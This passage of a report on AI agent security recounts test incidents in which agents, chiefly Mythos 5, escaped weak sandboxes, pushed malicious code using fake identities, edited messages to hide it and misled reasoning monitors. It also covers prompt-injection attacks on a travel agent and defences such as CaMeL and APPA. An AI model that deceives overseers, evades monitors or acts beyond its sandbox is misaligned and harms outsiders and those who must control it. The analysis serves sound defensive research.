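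AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents took 19 actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The agent had hidden some of its traffic with the anonymity network Tor, which set off a general security alert. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

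No agent escaped AISI's virtual machines or attacked its internal systems, but the sandbox was not set up to protect anyone outside AISI.

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

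### The models' own conduct

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, because the models had been told they were in a simulation. By September it had revised that view and faulted the models for dismissing evidence that their targets were real and for pursuing the task recklessly. It still believed that working isolation would have prevented the incidents.

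The strongest evidence concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers showed individual outputs from the incident to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified signs that the systems were real in its written reasoning after only 1% of its actions.

The researchers then replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When the model was about to commit to the malicious package, stronger signs of a real network raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. An unambiguous statement that the server was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route, but it still looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays.

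*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in replays of AISI's incident with simulated tools. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would cause harm, but it continued the attack in every sample. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said this would harm real people.

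These replays began in the middle of an attack, so they show how hard the models were to stop, not how often they would start one. They were also simulations, so a model that says so is correct. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had also claimed that real targets were simulated.

The results are a reason not to rely on instructions as a boundary, because their effect can fade as the agent works, while a network rule stays equally effective. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three turns since.

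A model's reasoning can mislead the monitors that read it. Anthropic found that one set of these monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's arguments led them to classify the targets as simulated. Its newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught these behaviours.

Giving a model a way to stop can also help. When researchers told the internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it stopped soon after its target disappeared in every replay. OpenAI's incident had also begun with an impossible task, and AISI reported that some of its agents wrongly believed there was no permitted solution.

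Newer models have behaved better in tests. In Anthropic's simulated version of the misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A later test measured how often models in a deliberately weakened sandbox used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.2's output also more often included suspicions that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

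Even 3% would be too high for a sandbox to depend on if agents ran thousands of tasks a day. AISI (2026) likewise argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

### When the confined program looks for flaws

An attacker had to find a flaw in Java before sending out a hostile applet, and the applet could not devise a new attack if the first one failed. An LLM agent can examine its sandbox, try something, read the error message and try again. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. An agent may also start looking for flaws without an outside attacker, just because the sandbox is preventing it from finishing a task.

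Capable agents make slow patching more dangerous. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents recognized that the Linux kernel they were running on had a publicly known flaw, and adapted a published exploit to their machine. Operators who were slow to install fixes could once hope that nobody would attack their sandbox in the meantime, but a capable agent inside it may check for known flaws as part of its work.

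Agents can also pool what they find. At OpenAI, the notes in the package store made one agent's discovery available to others, even in separate evaluations. Deleting each container after use did not erase the notes, because the store outlasted the containers. Operators who isolate agents from the internet therefore also need to prevent them from communicating with each other, including through shared storage.

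Defenders can run the same search first. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes new offline environments for training and testing. The company's strongest models attacked these environments and found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. Such a search can find flaws for engineers to fix, but it cannot prove that none remain.

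Much of the necessary work is still ordinary engineering. Models in the misconfigured tests could reach the internet without a clever escape, and trying to connect from inside each sandbox before starting the model would have revealed the open connection. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI has since tightened its internet controls, added live monitoring, and revised how it designs evaluations.

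The three conditions for a reference monitor still apply, and they cover more components than a diagram of the sandbox might suggest. OpenAI's package store was part of the boundary because it controlled what agents could fetch from outside, and it had far too many features for anyone to analyse completely. A read-only copy of the packages an agent needs, on a server with no internet connection, would be less convenient but leave much less to check.

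## Permitted actions taken for the wrong party

A perfect sandbox would restrict Chris's travel agent to the files, tools and addresses it needs, including his inbox, his passport details, the airlines' booking tools and his card. The agent could still email his passport details to a stranger or pay for the wrong flight without exceeding these permissions. Every access check would pass because Chris granted the access and the checks do not examine whose purpose an action serves.

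### The compiler that overwrote the bills

An agent misled in this way is a confused deputy, like the Java font library that opens a private file for an applet. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a lightly altered story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler collected statistics in a file there, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the bills.

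Hardy describes problems with the obvious repairs. The compiler could reject file names in SYSX, but some users might have good reason to write there. It could reject the billing file by name, but then somebody would have to update the compiler for every new sensitive file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its own authority and its user's, but soon found that some programs needed more than two authorities. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

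### What capabilities fix

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it a capability for the debugging output instead of a file name. A user who is not allowed to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to give, so the compiler would not need to check names.

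Capabilities protect the deputy when the attacker has to designate the target, but not when the deputy properly holds several capabilities and the attacker only influences which one it uses. Suppose the compiler holds capabilities for both the statistics and the billing file, and a number supplied by the user determines where it writes. The user can then pick the file without passing a capability. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) proves that capabilities cannot prevent every confused deputy attack. It identifies restrictions on programs that would make capabilities sufficient, but concludes that these restrictions make a language useless for almost all practical purposes. Tracking provenance, or which values an attacker could have influenced, gives the same protection with fewer restrictions.

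Capabilities usually do not stop an LLM agent from using its rights for the wrong party. Chris gives his agent the right to read mail, send mail and make payments. A hostile web page cannot add to these rights, but its text can influence which ones the model uses and for what purpose.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Fifteen years before Hardy's paper, Lampson asked in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the data reaching the program's owner. He noted that even after a system has blocked all unauthorized access, the program can harm the customer by not performing as advertised or by leaking the data. Unlike poor work, a leak usually leaves no evidence in the output.

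The program might leave data in a temporary file that its owner can read. It might encode data in the bill for its services, because the owner must get a copy. Or it might vary how heavily it uses the machine, so that another program can read the data from the slowdowns. Lampson called this last method a covert channel, because nobody intended it to carry information.

Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop the leaks, but Lampson considered this impractical. He proposed that the customer calculate the bill from published prices and that the service accept or reject it, as with a purchase order. The program then cannot control what the bill contains.

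An agent that books flights poses the same problem because it must send information to the airline. If it has read Chris's private email, it can copy a passage into the "special requests" field of a booking. Egress control would allow this because the airline is an approved destination. The harness could apply Lampson's approach by filling in the form from Chris's stored details and letting the model choose only the flight. The choice of flight could still carry a little information, but far less than a free-text field.

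### Authorities and permits in Telescript

Telescript's agents acted for their owners on other people's computers, so its designers had to decide how to limit delegated power. Each agent had an authority, the person or organization it represented, which it could neither hide nor falsify. According to White, an agent had to prove its authority whenever it entered a region, a group of computers under one operator. A host could then refuse entry to agents of some authorities, or bill the right authority.

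Besides capping an agent's lifetime, size and computation, its permit determined which restricted instructions it could execute, such as the one for creating another agent. The Telescript engine blocked any instruction the permit did not allow, and destroyed an agent that exceeded a cap. The agent's owner, the place it was visiting and the region could each assign it a permit, and the agent could do only what all three allowed:

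effective permit = owner's permit ∩ place's permit ∩ region's permit

The effective permit therefore changed whenever the agent travelled. An agent could not give agents it created any right it lacked, and it had to share its allowance with them. White's sample shopping agent also limited itself to 90% of its time and computation, leaving enough for the trip home. The permit's spending cap covered only computation, so it did not limit what the agent could charge to a card.

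Establishing whose agent had arrived was harder than White's account suggests. Vigna pointed out in *Mobile Agents* (2004) that an agent has many identities, including those of its developer, the signer of its code, the person who dispatched it and the last host it visited. It is unclear which a host should authenticate. A rule based only on the sender ignores the last host, which may have altered the agent. Vigna argued that a rule covering all the identities would be so complex that administrators would make mistakes. A malicious host could also "brainwash" an agent by changing its code or memory, and others would still attribute the agent's actions to one of its original identities.

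LLM agents have the same problem. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. When resuming a session, all three loaded a forged record in the saved transcript as a message from the user. Anyone who can write to that file can therefore give instructions in the user's name. When one of these programs creates another agent to handle part of a task, the new agent also inherits its parent's permissions, whereas a Telescript agent could create another with a smaller permit.

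### Whether permits would protect AI agents

*Back to the Future*, a recent essay by General Magic veterans, argues that Telescript's agents were safer than today's. The essay contrasts Telescript's permits and authorities, which the language's engine enforced by fixed rules, with AI companies' promises to build responsibly.

In the earlier airline example, American's host raises the stored United fare, and the misled agent books American's flight. The agent stays within its lifetime, size and computation limits, uses only instructions it has the right to use, and still represents Chris. Nothing in the permit distinguishes this purchase from the one Chris wanted. Similarly, an LLM agent uses about as much time and computation to email a passport to a thief as to email an itinerary to a colleague.

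Permits do limit the damage. A lifetime limit might have cut short the longest runs in Anthropic's incidents, and a $400 limit on Chris's card would cap what a thief could spend. Combining several parties' limits also suits LLM agents, because the user, the harness's operator and the tool server each have something to protect. These limits are worth having, as the essay argues, but it is less convincing as evidence that Telescript had solved agent safety. AT&T shut down its Telescript network, so few attackers probably had much reason to look for weaknesses. Current agents also have more fixed rules than the essay suggests, including the sandboxes and brokers described in the previous section.

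### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the modern form of the confused deputy problem. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types the instructions. In indirect prompt injection, which matters more here, the attacker puts the instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will read while working for someone else.

Hardy's compiler at least received the file name separately from its instructions. A model receives Chris's request and a stranger's email in the same context, where nothing reliably marks which sentences have authority. The harness can add a rule telling the model to ignore instructions in emails, and this often helps. But Li and colleagues point out that a rule written in the prompt meets none of the three conditions for a reference monitor. The model can fail to follow it, other text can undermine it, and nobody can verify that it works.

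Suppose Chris writes: "Book the flight Dana recommends in her email if it costs no more than $400, and send her the itinerary." Dana recommends a $310 United flight. Another email in Chris's inbox, with the subject "Boston flight", says the airline requires an identity check before booking and gives an address for passport scans.

Without a defence, the harness searches the inbox and adds both emails to the context. The model requests the passport file, then requests an email sending it to the address. The harness carries out both requests because the agent may read the file's folder and use the mail tool, and the mail server is an approved destination. The agent then books the United flight and reports success, so Chris has no reason to suspect anything.

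### The same email under CaMeL

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them when the data is about to have an effect. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this technique to LLM agents and builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the agent's work between two models.

The planning model receives Chris's request and the tool descriptions, but never the emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. To extract something from an email, the program calls a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value. An interpreter runs the program and gives each value two labels. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one records the value's sources and the other records who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' labels against a security policy.

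| Step in the program | What the hostile email can do | What CaMeL does |
|---|---|---|
| Search the inbox for Dana's advice | Appear in the results | Stores the results without showing them to the planning model |
| Extract the flight number and Dana's address | Make the quarantined model return false values | Labels both values as coming from the inbox |
| Continue only if the fare is at most $400 | Influence whether the condition holds | Allows only the two outcomes already in the program |
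| Book the flight | Substitute another flight under $400 | Allows the booking if the policy lets an email determine the flight |
| Send the itinerary | Substitute the attacker's address | Blocks the message, because the itinerary's permitted readers do not include that address |

The demand for a passport scan has no effect, because the program contains no step that opens the passport file and the email cannot add one. The substituted flight is harder to block, because a policy that stops emails from determining the flight would also block Dana's recommendation, which Chris asked the agent to follow. If the policy lets emails determine the flight, the attacker can still get Chris onto a $399 flight with two stops.

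### CaMeL's results and its cost

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel environments. It plants injections in the data the agent reads, then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it completed the attacker's. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance.

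Later measurements confirm the security but show a larger cost. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, ran several defences on 15 models with downloadable weights, 13 of them small. Their averages include two defences described below:

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 16.66% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 4.85% | 63,400 |
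| CaMeL | 24.9% | 0.14% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0% | 17,100 |

CaMeL let through only 20 of 13,935 attacks. But small models often failed to write a program that would run, and one model failed to do so in 68% of runs.

CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. In *AutoDojo* (2026), which adds newly generated attacks to AgentDojo's, CaMeL lowered GPT-4o-mini's completion rate from 66.7% to 26.3% and that of the newer GPT-5.4-mini from 77.2% to 52.6%. With CaMeL, the new attacks succeeded in none of GPT-4o-mini's runs and 1.8% of GPT-5.4-mini's, compared with 52.4% and 8.7% without a defence. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested five models on 112 professional tasks that several agents carried out together. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude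 Fable 5.

Some of the drawbacks come from planning before reading. The planning model must know the format of each tool's output in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the formats to the tool descriptions. It also cannot plan for a request such as "deal with whatever Dana asks for", because the steps depend on an email it is not allowed to see. According to the survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), most defences do not support such tasks.

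*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a task of this type given to CaMeL without its policy checks, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that took each instruction from the file and called the matching tool, so whoever had written the file controlled the agent. Two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. One was a similar case, in which a document directed a payment, and CaMeL's designers had excluded it from the attacks the system was meant to stop. The other was an artefact of the scoring, which counted a quotation from a hotel review as an attack. Several independently designed systems fail on the same cases, which suggests a limit of information-flow control in general, since the user has asked the agent to follow untrusted text.

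The policies also matter. In the same reruns, 138 of 141 attacks of one type succeeded on one model with the policy checks off. Turning the checks on stopped every attack, but far fewer tasks succeeded. Peters-Gill and colleagues also left the policies off, yet only 0.2% of their attacks succeeded with CaMeL, compared with 12.9% without it. Presumably most of their attacks tried to add an action, which CaMeL's fixed program prevents without any policy.

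### When one agent instructs another

All the successful attacks on CaMeL in that experiment crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent fetched the data from a database, where an attacker had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent's program correctly treated the data as untrusted. It then put the summary into a message telling a third agent what to send. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, and its planning model added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

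Each agent ran CaMeL correctly, but the receiving agent could not tell which words came from the user. Vigna's question about identity applies here to the parts of a single message. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, in practice, no hierarchy of separately protected agents can rule out such attacks if any of its tools returns untrusted data. Their solution sends the instruction and the data separately and keeps the data's labels attached. With this change, no attack succeeded, and the completion rate fell by another 3.2 points on average.

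### Who writes the policy

Progent checks each tool call against a list of permissions for the current task. For Chris's booking, the list might allow one payment of up to $400 to an airline. The agent's own model writes the list from the user's request and updates it as the work proceeds.

Xu and colleagues found that this made the protection depend on the model it was protecting. For 14 of the 15 models, the lists allowed at least one attack. They also blocked 25% to 77% of the changes the agents tried to make while under attack. Within two model families, the larger models were easier to attack, and the permissions they wrote did not make up for it.

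Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLite, uses ordinary code to decide whether to permit an action. The model commits to a list of actions before it reads any outside data. The code then permits an action only if the user's request states every value that determines whom or what the action affects, such as a recipient or an amount. No attack succeeded in 13,935 runs. But if Chris asks for "the flight Dana recommends", the flight number appears only in an email, so CapLite has to ask him to confirm it. The benchmark had no user to answer such questions, so Xu and colleagues counted those runs as failures. CapLite also does not control the text of a message, which could still contain something the attacker wrote.

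### Capabilities that expire

Permissions often outlast the reason for them. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a reference monitor that gives coding agents temporary capabilities. In one example, an agent adding a timeout option to a program starts with access to one source file and its tests. When the change affects a second file, the agent requests access to it, and PORTICO grants the request because a contract written for the task allows it. Once the tests pass, PORTICO revokes the capability. The agent may still have the file's name in its context, but it can no longer open the file.

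Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same access at the same moments but never revoked it. Both completed all ten tasks. When the agent tried to read the file again afterwards, PORTICO refused all ten attempts, while the other version allowed them all. In another six tests, a model received a hostile instruction to reuse an old permission to change files, alter the project's history or contact an outside server. The model succeeded in all six tests when the permission had not been revoked, and in none when it had.

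Revocation shortens the period in which an injection can do harm, but it does not help while the agent still holds the capability. If Chris's agent loses the right to pay as soon as it has booked, a hostile email that it reads later cannot cause a second purchase, but one that it reads before booking can still influence the first.

### Recovering from a refusal

CaMeL labels each value separately. An ordinary agent's model reads everything in one context, so a cautious monitor has to give the whole context a single label. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, write the label as (R, t), where R is the set of people who may receive the information and t is how far the monitor trusts it. When the agent reads something with the label (R′, t′), the context's label becomes:

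(R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

Suppose the label starts as ({Chris, Dana, United}, trusted). Chris's agent reads public airline reviews written by strangers, and the label becomes ({Chris, Dana, United}, suspicious). It then opens a medical note that only Chris and United may see, and the label becomes ({Chris, United}, suspicious). The agent can no longer write to Dana. If payments require a trusted context, it cannot book the flight either. Further reading never lifts these restrictions, so a single web page can stop the agent from finishing its work.

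APPA gives the agent ways to continue. An outside authority, such as a manager or a fixed rule, can approve one exact call without changing the label. The agent can also read untrusted material in a branch, a copy of its context that APPA later discards. The branch may return only values in a form fixed in advance, such as a flight number, a price and a number of stops. This form excludes an instruction to send a passport but allows a false flight number, so whoever sets up APPA must decide whether to trust such values.

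The timing of the check also matters. One tool in Kravchenko and colleagues' tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A monitor that checked only the label as it stood before the call would allow the call and detect the problem afterwards. APPA calculates the label that the call would produce and blocks the call before it starts. In 1,320 protected runs with three models, no attack succeeded.

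### Filters and new attacks

Filters are easier to add. They remove or flag incoming text that looks like an injection, and the agent works as before. In *PromptArmor* (2025), a filter that uses GPT-4.1 reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 54.53% to zero. But those attacks were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can study a filter and rewrite the injection until it gets through (an adaptive attack). Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks bypassed defences that depend on a model's judgment, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* draws the same conclusion about heuristic defences.

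Fixed attacks are also a weak test of defences. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), none of the selected original attacks worked on a recent model, even without a defence. Of a newly generated set, 17.5% succeeded without a defence, 20% with MELON, 7.5% with PromptArmor and 2.5% with CaMeL. With PromptArmor, 90% of tasks still worked, compared with 27.5% with CaMeL. The attack rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a set of about 40 attacks, so PromptArmor may have let through only two more than CaMeL. The researchers built the set from a taxonomy of injections, and an attacker who targeted PromptArmor might do better.

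Newer models also resist many injections on their own. Peters-Gill and colleagues tried 949 injections on GPT-5.5 with no defence in place, and the model followed none of them. They warn against reading this as immunity, because large-scale adaptive testing has found successful attacks on every leading model it covered.

### Whether strict policies make agents useless

An agent that completes a quarter of its tasks is of little use, even if it is secure. The measurements for CaMeL on small models support this objection, but other results suggest that much of the drop in completed tasks comes from refusing an action without offering a way to continue.

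In PORTICO, for example, the agent completed 21% of one set of coding tasks with only its starting permissions. It completed 87% when it could request temporary capabilities, compared with 97% for looser systems. APPA similarly completed 88% of a set of simulated office tasks with the GPT-5.6 Luna model. This fell to 56.5% without the temporary branches, and to 35% when APPA stopped suggesting ways around a refusal. Unprotected agents completed 90% to 92.5%, but between 30% and 39.5% of the attacks on them succeeded. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports near-perfect security with no loss of completed tasks for a system called RANDORI.

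These figures probably overstate how well the defences work. Their designers could see the test tasks when they wrote the policies, and Santos-Grueiro used the same contracts to control the agents and to score them. In additional tests on real software projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 tasks, while the version without revocation completed all 42. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long a contract takes to write, and an ordinary user like Chris will not write one for each trip.

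A harness can reduce the burden by being strict only about actions that are hard to undo. Chris's agent could read and compare anything, while fixed rules cover payments, messages to new recipients and access to his passport. A stranger's text will still have real influence in some cases, such as when Chris asks the agent to follow an email's advice. Limits like those in Telescript's permits are most useful there. If the email recommends a flight, no label can establish that it is a good one, but a spending cap can keep Chris from paying more than $400 for it.

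## What a hostile host can do to an agent

Sandboxes, brokers and information-flow labels run on machines that the defender controls. A mobile agent loses that advantage when it leaves home.

*(How) Can Mobile Agents Do Secure Electronic Transactions on Untrusted Hosts?* (Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle, 2003) lists the attacks a hostile host can carry out, following an earlier model by Hohl. The host can read an agent's code and data, including any keys, and watch which branches the agent takes. It can also change the code, the data and the branches taken. It can pose as a different host, listen to the agent's exchanges with other agents, and give false answers when the agent asks the operating system for information such as the time. It can also refuse to run the agent, or run it more than once.

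### Undercutting a rival by one dollar

Suppose Chris sends out a mobile agent that may spend up to $400 on a flight. United quotes $310, and the agent stores this offer and moves to American's host. American usually charges $340, but if it didn't know about United's offer, it would quote $285 to win the customer.

| What American's host does | What the agent loses | What Chris pays |
|---|---|---|
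| Quotes a fare without looking inside the agent | Nothing | $285 |
| Reads United's offer and quotes one dollar less | Secrecy | $309 |
| Reads the $400 limit, erases United's offer and quotes $399 | Secrecy and integrity | $399 |
| Holds the agent until United's offer expires, then charges its usual fare | Availability | $340 |

Secrecy means that the host cannot learn the information the agent carries. Integrity means that the host cannot alter the agent or its results, and availability means that the agent can run and return. NIST's guide adds accountability and anonymity. Protecting one property does not protect the others. If United encrypts its offer so that only Chris can read it, American can no longer see the price and undercut it by a dollar, but it can still delete the encrypted record.

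The one-dollar undercut is hard to detect. American changes nothing in the agent and quotes a fare it will honour, so signatures and state appraisal do not reveal it. Chris pays less than United's price and has no way of knowing that he could have saved another $24.

Wilhelm, Staamann and Buttyán, in *On the Problem of Trust in Mobile Agent Systems*, also use the buyer's maximum price as an example of information an agent needs but its host should not see. They note that hiding it inside complicated code may not help, because the host can offer the agent a fare, see whether it accepts, reset it and try another fare. If the highest acceptable fare is one of 512 whole-dollar amounts, nine trials are enough to find it, since each answer can halve the range.

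When a program runs on Chris's own computer, Chris can rely on it to run correctly, run only once, and have a reasonably accurate clock. Wilhelm and colleagues note that programmers rarely think about these guarantees, and that a mobile agent loses all of them.

### Why software alone seemed unable to help

Farmer and colleagues explained in 1996 why they thought an agent's owner could not prevent such attacks. Their argument has five premises:

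1. The owner cannot tell what software a host is running. A program sent to inspect the host would run on that host, which could falsify the report. The host could also treat test agents honestly and cheat only in rare, profitable cases.
2. An agent is only data until a host executes it. The host decides what each instruction does, and nothing in the agent can make it follow the rules of the programming language.
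3. A host must be able to read the instructions and values it uses. If the agent arrives encrypted, the host needs the key, and if the agent carries the key, the host can read that as well.
4. The owner usually cannot recognize a wrong result. If Chris already knew the cheapest fare, he would not have sent the agent.
5. A host can stop an agent, or decline to send it on to its next destination.

An agent therefore cannot protect itself by checking its own code or data, because the host can skip the check or change its result to "passed". It also cannot prove its identity with a private key, because a host that has read the key can use it too. Farmer and colleagues conclude that nobody can reliably tell an agent from its clone.

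Bennet Yee, who proposed a protected "sanctuary" for mobile agents in 1997, traced the difficulty to the lack of a trusted computing base on the server. Without one, according to the abstract of a grant for this work published by Grantome, an agent cannot keep secrets from the server and has no guarantee of running at all. Claessens and colleagues also considered it impossible to prevent the attacks. They thought a defence could only make an attack useless or let the owner detect it. They compared this with network encryption, which makes a message unintelligible but does not stop anyone from intercepting it.

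The argument is convincing for ordinary programs on ordinary computers, but some of its premises have exceptions. Cryptographers have found ways to compute on data the computer cannot read, and secure hardware can report what software a machine has loaded. Some results are also easy to check even though they are hard to find. The last premise is the strongest, because the owner of a machine can always switch it off.

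The argument also assumes that hosts have reasons to cheat. Farmer and colleagues acknowledged that a large organization such as the US Defense Department might run agents among hosts that trusted each other. Claessens and colleagues considered restricting agents to trusted hosts, but thought this was too socially or legally complicated for many uses. The restriction would also make it harder for an unknown company to offer a new service, although openness to newcomers was one of the attractions of mobile agents.

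### False answers and refusals

Even if the code were perfectly protected, so that American could not read Chris's agent, change it or make it skip a step while it ran on American's premises, the agent would still have to ask American for its fares and baggage fees. Even a provably correct program can choose the wrong flight if the answers are false.

A signature can prove that the answer came from American, but not that it is true. Signatures help more with other companies' information, since American cannot alter a fare that United has signed. But only American has an authoritative record of its own seats and prices, so the agent has no independent record to check American's answers against. Farmer and colleagues assumed that airlines would tell agents the truth about fares, as they did on the telephone.

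American can also disconnect the box or delay its messages. Chris can set a deadline and send another agent if the first one does not return. This limits the delay but may not recover an expired fare. He may not be able to tell a dishonest host from one with a broken network connection.

Modern designs have the same limits. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for proving that an output came from a particular LLM agent, even if the host running the agent is malicious. The system's guarantees cover only outputs that eventually arrive, and do not rule out delay or suppression. The paper also assumes that the outside services an agent uses behave as specified.

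### The parties around an LLM agent

A 1990s host controlled everything about an agent while it was there. An LLM agent usually depends on several parties, each with a different amount of control:

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud operator running the harness | Prompts, tool results, generated code and any credentials in the harness | Anything the harness does, including which model it calls and which outputs reach the user |
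| Model provider | The whole context in each request | The model's responses, including its tool calls |
| Router between harness and model | The same requests and responses, and the credential the harness uses to reach the router | The requests, the responses and the choice of model |
| Tool server | The calls it receives | Its answers and its descriptions of its tools |
| Web page or screen | Usually just the agent's visits, clicks and typing | The text and images the agent reads |

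The cloud operator is the closest match to the malicious host in 1990s mobile code security. If Chris runs the harness on his own laptop, he removes the cloud operator but not the other parties.

Grigor and colleagues cite real cases in which developers operating supposedly autonomous agents impersonated them for financial gain. Other developers allegedly manipulated their agents' outputs to advertise cryptocurrency tokens or authorize salary payments.

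An operator can also bias an agent's answer without forging anything. A language model can give different answers to the same request, so the operator can run the agent repeatedly and release only the answer it prefers. If the agent recommends American's flight in 10% of runs, the chance of at least one such recommendation in 20 runs is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Proof that the answer came from the agent would not reveal the selection, because the agent did produce it.

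### Malicious routers

A router is a service that gives a harness access to many providers' models through one connection, which can save developers money and trouble. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the harness's encrypted connection ends at the router, so the router handles every prompt, response, tool input and tool output in readable form. If the router changes a tool call, a coding agent may run the altered command with the developer's authority.

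Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers bought through online marketplaces and shops, and 400 free ones found in public communities. One paid and eight free routers, about 2% of the total, inserted malicious code into responses. Two routers tried to avoid detection, for example by attacking only under certain conditions. Seventeen routers touched Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted, and one drained cryptocurrency from a wallet whose private key the researchers had exposed.

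These rates come from an informal part of the market and may not apply to large commercial routers. They may also be too low for the routers in the sample, because a router that attacks selectively can behave well throughout a test.

An honest router can expose its users too, for instance if it uses a leaked key or sends traffic through a badly protected service. To study this risk, Liu and colleagues set up weakly configured decoys. Strangers sent traffic through them, including 440 Codex sessions, which exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already in a mode that does not ask for approval. Attackers can also target the routing software. In March 2026, two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular open-source router, appeared on PyPI and collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets.

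In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode handle model responses that a router has altered, using 400 malicious changes. The crudest changes replaced the whole response. Subtler ones added an action to the genuine response, or rewrote the explanation to match the new action. Without extra protection, none of the four agents defended against any of the changes. A list of permitted commands and a second model that reviewed responses both helped, but neither fully solved the problem.

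Fu and colleagues assumed that the router was malicious, so their result shows what such a router can do, not how likely an agent is to encounter one. It also shows why training a model to resist prompt injection is not enough, since the router can change the response after the model produces it. A harness that treats every response as potentially hostile, as L3M's designers do, can refuse a forbidden tool call without knowing whether the model or the router wrote it, but it cannot stop the router from reading the context.

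### Models sold under another name

A provider or reseller can also charge a customer for one model and run a cheaper one. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that customers choose a model by name but receive only text, so they cannot detect occasional substitution from a single response. Honest providers also run the same model with different settings, so unusual output is weak evidence of fraud.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) investigates "shadow APIs", services that resell access to leading models without documenting how they obtain it, often in countries where the developers do not sell it. The researchers found 17 such services used in 187 research papers and tested three of them in depth. Each of the three offered eight models. The researchers sent a fixed set of questions to all 24 combinations of service and model, then compared the style of the answers with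 that of answers from known models.

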